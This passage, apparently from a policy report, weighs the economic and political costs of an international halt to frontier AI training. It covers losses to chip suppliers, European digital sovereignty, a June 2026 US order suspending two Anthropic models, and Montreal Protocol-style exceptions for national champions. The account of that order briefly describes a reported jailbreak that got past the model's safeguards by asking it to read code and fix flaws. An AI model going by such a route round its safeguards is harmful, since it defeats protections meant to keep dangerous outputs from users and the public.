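The United Kingdom has less to lose. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Alphabet owns it, so most of the lost profit would be American. Britain would lose some research jobs and the tax on them, and perhaps the influence that comes with having a frontier developer in its capital. DeepMind's scientists could still work on narrow AI for biology or weather forecasting. Britain could also lose some of the roughly £31 billion that American technology companies pledged to invest there in September 2025, mainly in AI infrastructure. That total is about 1 per cent of a year's GDP, spread over several years, and the companies would probably still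 build part of the infrastructure to serve British users.

### Users and countries that are behind

The European Union as a whole buys far more AI than it makes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", or large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hopes private investors will add €20 billion. Brookings compares that with the $700 billion that the five American companies may spend this year.

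Europe therefore has less to lose today, outside the Netherlands and a few suppliers such as Zeiss. Its main loss would come later, from going without AI systems that would have made its workers more productive. If a halt lowered EU growth by half a percentage point a year, the economy would be about 2.5 per cent smaller after five years than without one, a gap of more than €450 billion a year. Half a point is only an illustration. Someone who thinks firms will need a decade to absorb today's models would choose a lower figure. Kokotajlo, who thinks GDP could double every year even under Plan A's slowdown, would choose a much higher one, provided the AI stayed under control.

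Countries that only use AI would lose a lot from a halt, but those losses have no obvious victim. A Dutch engineer who loses her job at ASML knows why, whereas a German office worker would never find out how much more she might have earned in 2032. Governments tend to hear more from people like the engineer, so it is easier to win support for a halt in countries that only use AI than the size of their losses would suggest.

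Countries that are behind could also gain from a halt. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country that fears this kind of dependence has some reason to welcome a freeze, since each new generation of models would otherwise make it more dependent.

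How much such a country gains would depend on where the coalition set the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their chips and talent to build competitive frontier models within a few years, although they would probably need much more investment to keep up as the frontier moved. A halt that fixed the limit at the current frontier would suit them well, because they could catch up while the leaders waited. Under MIRI's limit, which is far below the frontier, American companies would go on selling models they had trained before the halt, and a European company could not legally train one to match. The gap would stop growing but would last as long as the halt.

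Open-weight models, which anyone can download, soften this somewhat. Brookings points out that near-frontier Chinese ones cost very little to obtain. Under MIRI's rules, a European company could run one and adapt it with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. But a government that wants to depend less on the United States may not want to rely on Chinese models instead.

### The losses side by side

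All the amounts in the last column are estimates based on company figures, announced plans and the assumptions given above. The annual amounts for suppliers are lost sales, not lost GDP.

| Partner | Main loss | What would survive | Rough size (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Sales of lithography machines | Maintenance, some upgrades, machines for other chips | €12–18 billion a year, equal to 1–1.5% of GDP |
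| Taiwan | Sales of AI processors | Phone and computer chips, processors for existing models | $11 billion a year if half of 2025 sales went, just over 1% of GDP |
| South Korea | Memory sales and high memory prices | Memory for phones, computers and existing models | $35 billion a year if chip exports fell by a fifth, nearly 2% of GDP |
| Japan | Equipment sales, SoftBank's investment, Noetra's larger models | Most equipment and materials sales | ¥1.25 trillion a year if equipment sales fell by a quarter, 0.2% of GDP, plus investment losses |
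| United Kingdom | Frontier research jobs, planned data centres | Narrow AI research, data centres for existing models | Part of £31 billion in pledges, at most 1% of one year's GDP, plus lost jobs |
| European Union | Future productivity | Use of existing models | €450 billion a year after five years if growth fell by half a point, 2.5% of GDP |
| United Arab Emirates | Return on the Abu Dhabi campus, value of AI shares | Income from running existing models | Part of up to $200 billion, shared with American companies; the full sum is over a third of one year's GDP |
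| Saudi Arabia | Return on planned data centres | Income from running existing models | Part of $40 billion, at most 3% of one year's GDP |

For most suppliers, the loss is about as large as a mild recession. They could survive it, but it is large enough that their finance ministers would want to discuss it before signing. The annual losses would shrink as engineers and factories moved to other work. These figures exclude the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, which might be worth far more.

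### Who the halt cannot work without

How much a country would lose does not determine its bargaining power. The European Union as a user could lose more than anyone else in the table. The coalition could still stop frontier training without most EU members, but it could hardly do so without the Netherlands.

Making competitive AI processors requires advanced lithography, an advanced chip factory and high-bandwidth memory. A buyer that lacks one gains little from the other two. This gives the coalition some protection, since a Korean company that broke the rules and sold memory to a country with no advanced chip factory would do limited damage.

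China is a harder case because it can supply some of these things itself. Just Security cites public reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced about 200,000 of Huawei's AI processors in 2024. If China stayed outside the halt, the coalition would depend most on the suppliers of what China still makes poorly or in small quantities, above all Dutch lithography machines, but also Japanese equipment and Korean memory. Taiwan would also be indispensable, because inspectors tracking every new chip would have to start at TSMC's factories.

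The United States has leverage of its own. An earlier Brookings report (2026) concludes that almost no country can be self-sufficient in AI, because each depends on others for something. American export rules already cover some foreign-made equipment because it contains American technology, as ASML's machines do. Washington could also restrict access to chips or impose tariffs, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on it for their defence. But if it used such threats too freely, it would have trouble getting the same companies to open their records to inspectors for the next twenty years.

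A halt doesn't depend on the Gulf states withholding any product, but they would have the chips, money and electricity to continue frontier training. The 100,000 chips that are G42's share of one year's allocation could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within hours. Just Security raises the possibility of a Gulf government freezing payments, turning back to Chinese suppliers or even trying to seize the chips on its soil.

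Turning to China would not have helped an ally much in 2025. Huawei's first announced deployment abroad was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, all less advanced than Nvidia's latest. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide to have great influence over the rules for its use. The United States has that advantage while host countries still want new chips and repairs, but the hosts would gain influence once the chips had arrived and the coalition had stopped supplying better ones.

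### Would other countries join easily?

The AI Futures Project expects that getting the rest of the world to join Plan A would be "surprisingly easy", a phrase critics have focused on. One critic, the policy researcher Séb Krier, took the argument to be that other countries would agree because AI would otherwise take their jobs, make American dominance permanent or kill everyone. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the project never called these the only possible outcomes. It does not withdraw the claim that joining would be easy, and its restated reasoning on political realism discusses China rather than third countries.

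In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that people in Britain or India should be "terrified" of the United States reaching superintelligence first, even if they are sure that humans could control it. He thinks American companies could take their jobs and their countries' armed forces would be no match for America's, so almost any deal that prevents this should appeal to them. He says that the United States and China would consult other countries from the start and bring in most major ones within a year or two, but admits that "we sort of handwave over exactly how the negotiations go".

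In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (July 2026), the blogger Dave Friedman objects to this gap. He names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU among those with their own interests and leverage, and expects them to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and industrial income. In his view, Plan A assumes these conflicts away.

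The losses above suggest what each ally might ask for, though Friedman does not say which country would ask for what. The Netherlands and South Korea would want to be paid for lost sales. Taiwan would want protection, and Japan might want an exemption for Noetra. European users would want a promise that Washington could not suddenly cut off their access to existing models.

Friedman also complains that Plan A treats countries as convenient pieces of land. To make a broken deal less dangerous, the plan would put new Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival power could easily destroy them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this however good the economics were. Zvi does not think it would be especially hard "as long as the economics work out". With that condition he concedes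 a good deal to Friedman, because Canada would decide whether the economics had worked out.

Kokotajlo is probably right that many countries would prefer a deal to an American race to superintelligence. But they could still hold out for better terms, especially if they knew the others could not go ahead without them. Belgium would have little leverage, but the Netherlands would have a lot and could ask for more each time the coalition needed its consent to a new export rule. Friedman's account therefore fits the suppliers better, and Kokotajlo's fits countries that mainly use AI.

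A strict halt would also be harder to sell than Plan A. A halt on MIRI's terms would still spare other countries American dominance, but it would offer them no route to the frontier and far less growth to share. Other members would therefore have to pay for more of the suppliers' demands from their own budgets.

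## European digital sovereignty under American leadership

European governments would object to a halt however much ASML was paid, because they want digital sovereignty, the ability to decide how their countries use digital technology without a foreign government or company being able to cut them off or dictate the terms. Some officials use the term to mean reliable access to good technology, whoever makes it. Others mean the power to regulate technology, or having European companies that can build it.

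A government can usually pursue all of these aims at once, but a halt would affect each one differently. European companies could no longer try to build frontier AI, while European governments might gain more say over American companies than they have today. Europe's access to AI could become more or less secure, depending on who controlled the models the halt still allowed.

### Frozen dependence, or the end of a losing race

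The case against a halt is that a limit as low as MIRI's would preserve the American lead. Technological leads normally fade because copying what works costs less than discovering it. A halt would interrupt that process, and Dutch export officials would help protect the leading companies.

Access would also matter more under a halt. A customer who loses a model today can switch to a competitor's or wait a few months for a better one, but during a halt no better one would come. When the halt ended, American companies would restart with experienced researchers and perhaps stronger unreleased models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface, who warns that frontier expertise compounds and includes the ability to evaluate AI systems. Without that ability, European governments would have to take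 Washington's word for which models were dangerous and when training could safely resume.

The case for a halt starts with Europe's chances in the race, which look poor because American companies are spending much more. If the race continues, Europe's dependence will probably be worse in 2030 than it is today, so a fair comparison would set a halt against that future dependence.

A halt would also make it easier for Europe to prepare for losing access to American models. Today, if a European company takes two years to match an American model, its own model is obsolete by the time it is released. Under a halt, nobody could release a better one, so the European model would keep its value, as would today's open-weight models. A hospital could build its systems around one model and keep a second in reserve for years.

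Digital sovereignty would mean little if the United States reached superintelligence first. Europe would depend on a country that might no longer need European machines, markets or soldiers. If humans had lost control of the superintelligence, Europe could not depend on the United States or anyone else. European governments have more leverage before that point than after it, and a halt treaty would let them trade it for votes and inspection rights over the companies they rely on.

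Which of these arguments is better depends on who controls access and where the limit is set. The fear that a halt would lock in Europe's dependence is well founded if a limit like MIRI's comes with American control of the models. But it is a reason to oppose every possible halt only if one expects Europe to catch up if the race continues.

### The June 2026 access order

The fear of a cut-off comes from experience. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the US government at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, ordering it on national security grounds to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older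 ones running. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in Fable 5, which it had released earlier that week. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. An American official confirmed the order. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended putting national security ahead of revenue and ended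 with "America First. Always."

For years American export controls had covered chips and the tools for making AI. This order covered finished models and applied equally to allies and adversaries. As worded, it also shut out British officials, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

On Sunday the European Commission said that it was assessing the practical effects and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (The News International, *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision*, 2026). A spokesman called the order another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty (APA, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). On Monday Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described Europe as "an economic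 opportunity, not a security risk". She asked for cooperation on powerful new models, but also for quick measures to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the same week a large technology fair opened in Paris. Sovereignty dominated both gatherings, according to *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026). People most often named Mistral, a Paris developer backed by the French government, as Europe's answer to American AI. Critics elsewhere in the EU thought one national champion was a weak basis for a continent's plans.

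The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Anthropic had worked with regulators on stronger safeguards and added a new classifier that blocks attempts to exploit the model. Anthropic restored service gradually (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

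The interruption was short, and supporters of a halt could find it encouraging. One letter to one company had stopped a model worldwide within hours, and the leader of a halt coalition would need that power. Allies can reasonably find the same power frightening. Anthropic, an American company, got little explanation for the order, and a Dutch or Polish user could hardly expect more. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process, and it said that this order did not meet that standard.

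### Pacing the frontier or catching up with it

The argument moved from access to speed on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging leading developers to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also called for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Europe had already written much of this into law in August 2025, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei did not mention it.

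Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up his phrase "pace the frontier" in her State of the Union address on 16 September. She argued that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down on self-improving models, Europe should think so too. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU would bring the major AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help, but that she gave no date and named no companies. She also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models, verification, early warning and security. *State of the Union* (Keating, 2026) notes that she did not mention the United States by name.

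Her call for pacing fitted an economic position she took in the same speech, that Europe can get the most value from frontier AI without developing it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift, because in 2025 the Commission described European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence".

She proposed nothing close to a halt. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed how directly she spoke about the danger but said "clear red lines" were missing. He also asked what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Members of the European Parliament gave her a mixed reception. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

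Mistral, which had lobbied over the EU's AI Act years earlier, had rejected a slowdown the day before she spoke. It complained that some incumbents were using the moment "to consolidate their market position", according to the Reuters report *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). An executive at Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, called the American proposals "totally self-serving". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a French-American company that hosts open models, wanted to accelerate but supported putting independent evaluators inside AI companies.

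The French and German governments took a similar line. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could see the Americans' self-interest in making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry said stopping AI development was unrealistic given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. The ministry's statement is the closest thing to an official European answer to the idea of a halt.

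The complaint applies better to a halt than to Amodei's essay. Amodei asked leading developers to slow down voluntarily, and if only they did so, Mistral would find it easier to catch up. The critics must therefore expect the rules to reach smaller companies too. Ben Brooks of the German developer Black Forest Labs made that fear explicit when he objected to "arbitrary thresholds" that keep a gap between big laboratories and newcomers. A halt would bind every developer that reached the same limit.

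Both sides have self-interested motives. Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion in September, and the company wants to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. Much of that value would be hard to justify if Mistral could never train a frontier model. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has nonetheless accused the leading companies of more than self-interest. He told CNBC that they were using the safety debate to cover up their own "negligence", according to Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026).

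Mensch made his full case on 15 October in an essay called "Build or surrender". He wrote that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake", because whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. He thinks Europe made the same mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, about 1.4 per cent of the EU's GDP. Five days later he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and that apps built on foreign ones would cause a large trade deficit. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports similar views from Jarek Kutylowski of the German translation company DeepL, who said that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of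 engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

Von der Leyen and the head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, belong to the other camp, which would have Europe use frontier AI and let others build it. On trade, they can reasonably answer that businesses buy foreign models because they expect them to be worth more than they cost, so a deficit in AI would not by itself make Europe poorer. Mensch has a stronger argument about the seller's power to change the terms, as events in June had shown. A halt would increase that power unless buyers had guarantees.

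Neither camp has endorsed a halt, but the users could more easily accept one because they need dependable access to existing models, which a coalition could offer. The builders would want a limit high enough to let European companies reach the frontier, or an exception for those companies.

By the end of the year, public statements favoured the builders. On 13 November, Euronews reported that European leaders, joined by Mensch and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had discussed at a summit in Dublin how to build up the industry and develop the technology responsibly (*EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks*, 2026). On 30 November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI strategy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months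 to catch up with US and China*, 2026). On 3 December, less than a month after France signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, President Macron called for more public and private money for AI (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026).

The envoy's deadline for catching up, between late 2027 and mid-2028, would complicate the timing of a halt. A government that expects to catch up by then would want any halt to wait, while supporters of a halt fear that waiting so long could be fatal. A government that expects to miss the deadline should prefer an early halt, before the gap grows.

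### Fifteen per cent of the world's AI capacity

On 14 September a group that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager published a *Transformative AI Strategy* for Europe, with a numerical target for independence. The group wants Europe's share of the world's AI data centre capacity to rise from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). That would be a little less than the EU's share of the world economy. The EU has not adopted the target.

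To triple its share of world capacity, Europe would have to more than triple its own capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. If world capacity doubled by 2030, Europe would need six times as much as it has today, and if it quadrupled, twelve times. The Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple capacity within the EU, which would fall far short in either case.

A halt could make the 15 per cent achievable. If it removed the main reason for building ever larger training clusters and the world total stopped growing, Europe could reach that share by tripling its computing capacity. European data centres would use the extra chips to run permitted models under inspection, which would satisfy people who want secure access but not people who want to compete with OpenAI.

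The strategy also proposes that willing member states use the chokepoints Europe already controls, chiefly ASML's lithography machines, as leverage. A halt coalition would want to keep the same machines from non-members. These two uses conflict if European governments threaten to withhold equipment from coalition members such as Taiwan or South Korea. They could be compatible if Europe cooperated on export controls in return for a guaranteed share of new chips.

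### Terms that European governments might accept

No European government appears to have published conditions for joining a halt. Three demands are on record that bear on it:

- **Equal treatment.** The Commission said in June that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners.
- **Cooperation.** Virkkunen asked for it on powerful new models, and von der Leyen has offered joint evaluation and verification to Canada, the UK and others.
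- **Less dependence.** The Commission wants to reduce it quickly, and the German digital ministry treats it as a reason not to stop AI development at all.

The rest is inferred from what these governments fear and what they could bargain with. Their most natural next demand is guaranteed access to permitted models. A rule giving everyone equal access would not have kept the models running in June, when Americans lost them too. The coalition could instead place copies of the permitted models in European data centres and keep each one running until members voted to withdraw it. In an emergency, the United States might be allowed to suspend a model for two weeks before the vote. American companies would probably resist, because each extra copy would give thieves another target.

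European governments would probably also want joint decision rights, which the MIRI draft gives only to Washington and Beijing. The most valuable would be a veto over raising the limit. This would prevent Washington from lawfully restarting frontier training and leaving Europe behind, although it would not prevent secret work. A veto would also make the halt more durable. Requiring every member to agree regularly to renew the limit would make the halt less durable, because any one of them could end it by refusing.

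Builders would want more than access and votes. They might ask for a limit at today's frontier, which would let European companies catch up. That would make the halt somewhat less safe, because more companies would be working close to the limit and inspectors would have to monitor much larger training runs than MIRI's draft allows.

Guaranteed access would probably be the easiest of these terms for the United States to grant, and it might be enough for von der Leyen's camp. But she could not accept on Europe's behalf, because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and each member state remains responsible for its own national security. France could still reject a deal that satisfied the European Commission in order to protect Mistral.

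## Exceptions for national AI champions

France could sign on to a halt and then ask the other members for an exception to protect Mistral. If they agreed, Mistral could lawfully train larger models, and other governments would want the same for their own national champions, the companies they favour in an industry they consider strategic. With enough exceptions, the halt would no longer stop frontier development.

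### Five routes around the limit

The simplest request is for a higher compute limit for members that are behind. France might ask for 10²⁵ FLOP while everyone else stayed at the MIRI draft's 10²⁴, and could point out that the EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ as its threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. The halt would then have two limits, one ten times the other, and every member would want the higher one.

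The coalition could also exempt projects that have already begun. Japan could say that Noetra's investors committed their money before anyone had agreed to a halt. But American companies would probably have the largest unfinished training runs, so they would gain more from this rule than Noetra. Developers everywhere would also rush to start new runs before the deadline. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) similarly expects that some states would stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming.

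A government could also stretch the meaning of "application-specific" AI. The MIRI draft's exceptions for such work have no upper limit on compute. Japan or Germany could describe a large model for robots as factory equipment. But a model that lets a robot follow spoken instructions, recognise objects and plan its own work needs many of the capabilities of a general model, and engineers might adapt it to office work without much further training.

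Armed forces would ask for a defence exemption, saying they can't open secret sites to foreigners. The United States, France and Britain would have reason to want one. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres. Refusing would cause trouble even if a state had no secret programme, because its partners could not confirm this. Universities and national laboratories might seek a similar exemption for public research, arguing that safety work needs capable models to study. The defence exemption would probably do the most damage of these exceptions, since the other members could not measure what they had permitted.

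Finally, several mid-sized members could ask to build one frontier model together, arguing that inspectors can watch one shared project more easily than six national ones. That is true, but the project would add a developer at or near the frontier, and several governments would want copies of the model.

### Should a late starter stay in last place?

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 use about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, 300 times the MIRI limit. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts the median notable model of 2025 at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, so a newcomer could not legally match even an ordinary recent model. A French minister could fairly argue that a uniform limit burdens some countries more than others.

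The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a good precedent for giving those behind more time. It let developing countries use methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests, for ten years longer than rich ones. By their 2015 deadline, developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of the uses the treaty controlled, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

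The reply is that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it. Ten more years of methyl bromide did some extra harm to the ozone layer, but a single training run by a late starter could cause the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent. A limit of 10²⁵ would not let Mistral catch up either, because it is only a thirtieth of the largest runs. Mistral would need the full 3×10²⁶, and if every late starter got that, the coalition would have several new frontier developers to watch.

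This reply is convincing about safety, but it leaves the unfairness in place. The late starter would be held back because of a danger that the leaders did most to create. The coalition could offer it money, votes or access to existing models in return, though none of these would give France a frontier company of its own.

### What ten times the limit would buy

An exception would also become more valuable over time if algorithms kept improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after two years a run at the ordinary limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 9×10²⁴ FLOP does today. A run allowed 10²⁵ FLOP under an exception would achieve what 9×10²⁵ FLOP does today, which is nearly a third of the compute in the largest runs of 2026.

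Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Efficiency gain per year | A run at 10²⁴ in two years equals, today | A run at 10²⁵ in two years equals, today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4×10²⁴ | 4×10²⁵ |
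| 3 times | 9×10²⁴ | 9×10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 50 times | 2.5×10²⁷ | 2.5×10²⁸ |

At Epoch AI's best guess, the excepted run would outdo the largest runs of 2026 more than three times over.

All these rates come from years when anyone could do AI research, and a halt would restrict it. Progress might also slow because training runs stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews a study that retrained older kinds of model with and without later innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year, came from changes that help more as runs get larger.

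If that study is right, the ordinary limit would remain more effective than the table suggests, but an exception would also be more valuable. Ten times the compute would make the methods work better too, so the gain could be more than tenfold. Epoch AI cautions that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI limit, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far.

A second exception would be hard to refuse after the first. Once Mistral was allowed 10²⁵, Noetra would be further behind, so Japan could make the same argument France had made, and France could hardly object. The United Arab Emirates might then ask for an exception for G42, and the United States for an American company that trailed its rivals. Members without an exception would also have a new grievance, since a German developer held to 10²⁴ would be competing for customers with a French one allowed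 ten times as much. Once most members had exceptions, the effective limit would be 10²⁵, and France would have a reason to ask for more because Mistral would have lost its advantage.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023

European governments have already weakened an AI rule for the sake of national companies. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put binding obligations in the AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. The French developer Mistral was then two months old. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Mistral had 22 employees but soon met the head of the Commission's digital department and dined with President Macron. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been the French minister responsible for digital policy until the year before. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries,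 including the chancellor, between June and November.

On 9 November, German, French and Italian officials turned against any rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. A parliamentary adviser told the privacy association IAPP that, as he left the room, he would have put the law's chances at 10 per cent at most (*After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). Nine days later the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing a code of conduct instead of binding rules. They wanted the law to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", Rinke reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. A halt would regulate the technology itself, since it limits the training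 of a model whatever its use.

They got part of what they wanted. After 36 hours of talks in December, negotiators kept transparency rules for general-purpose models and placed stricter duties only on those above a compute threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory says GPT-4 was then the only model above it. In effect, the stricter duties applied to OpenAI but not to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive called the final law "perfectly manageable".

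The meetings show how much access the two companies had, but they don't prove that lobbying changed the governments' minds. Fortune (2023) describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, so it may have needed little persuading. Whether lobbying changed a government's mind hardly matters for a halt coalition, since the request for an exception would come from a government either way.

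The original plan would also have helped foreign companies. Fortune noted that it would have exempted GPT-4 from the binding rules, though not necessarily ChatGPT. In February 2024, two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and run Mistral's models on its servers. An American company might end up using an exception that a coalition granted to a European one, so the coalition should license a particular project at a particular site.

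### Methyl bromide after the ban

The Montreal Protocol has the longer record of exceptions. In 2005, rich countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a gas farmers had pumped into soil before planting, except for uses that the treaty's members agreed were critical. To get an exemption, a government had to show that there was no workable alternative and that existing stocks could not meet the need.

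American growers applied for exemptions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the government then took their requests to the treaty's members. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. For 2005, the European Community and seven countries requested 18,704 tonnes in more than 140 applications. They received 16,050 tonnes, 60 per cent of it for the United States. The largest American uses were for field tomatoes and strawberries, but the list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* also includes just under a tonne for smokehouse ham.

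In *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004), Pesticide Action Network complained that American consumption would rise to 37 per cent of its 1991 level in the year it should have ended. American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the entire American exemption, although growers were supposed to use stocks first. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel points out that stocks are private property and that some may be for other purposes, so growers might not have been able to buy them.

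Even so, the exemptions shrank to almost nothing:

| Year | Tonnes requested by rich countries | Tonnes approved | Of which United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

The European Community's last exemption was for 2008, and the United States' last was for 2016. By 2025 only Canada still had one, for 2.85 tonnes for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, the members noted Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026.

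Several rules helped limit use of the gas. Governments had to apply again for each year's use and submit a plan to stop using it. A committee of specialists reviewed every request, and later requests were not supposed to raise consumption except in unforeseen circumstances. The system still had gaps, because fumigating traded goods for quarantine has a separate exemption with no end date, and the panel suspects that unreported stocks total about 1,000 tonnes.

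A halt coalition could copy these rules but not the slow start. If it began with generous exceptions and tightened them over ten years, models trained in the first year would still exist at the end. Each tonne of gas did limited harm, and farmers could switch to other treatments as they became available. A trained model isn't used up, and Barnett notes that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte and that nobody could verify that every copy had been deleted.

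### Could allies use an exception?

An exception would matter little if no ally could use it. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Oxford proposal for pooling chips and talent, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues doubt that any mid-sized economy could stay at the frontier alone. In October 2025 the United States had computing clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading training run to cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and think national champions would duplicate one another's work and might need foreign owners.

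A halt would keep those costs from rising further. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. If each is about as fast as an H100, Jupiter could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in five days and one of 3×10²⁶ in about five months. Germany could therefore use an exception like France's without partners. Matching the largest runs would be harder than this suggests, because developers also need people who know how to do the work and computing power for experiments and failed attempts.

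An excepted project would probably have less trouble finding those people than Europe has today. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left for American companies, so it is weak evidence of how many would return while those companies were still racing. But under a halt, the excepted project might be the only place they could legally do frontier training. The project would also preserve the skills needed to restart the race.

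The project would still depend on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues assume continued access to American chips, which the United States could cut off. They also count on new methods to make up for a smaller budget. The MIRI draft would forbid most of these, since it would limit larger training runs to techniques on an approved list. Allies could use an exception to catch up using known methods, but only as long as the United States tolerated it.

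If the coalition granted any exception for general-purpose models, a joint project would be the least bad choice. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Members could train one model together and each run its own copy, so inspectors would have only one large training run to supervise. Mistral, however, would presumably prefer to train its own model.

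### Keeping exceptions small

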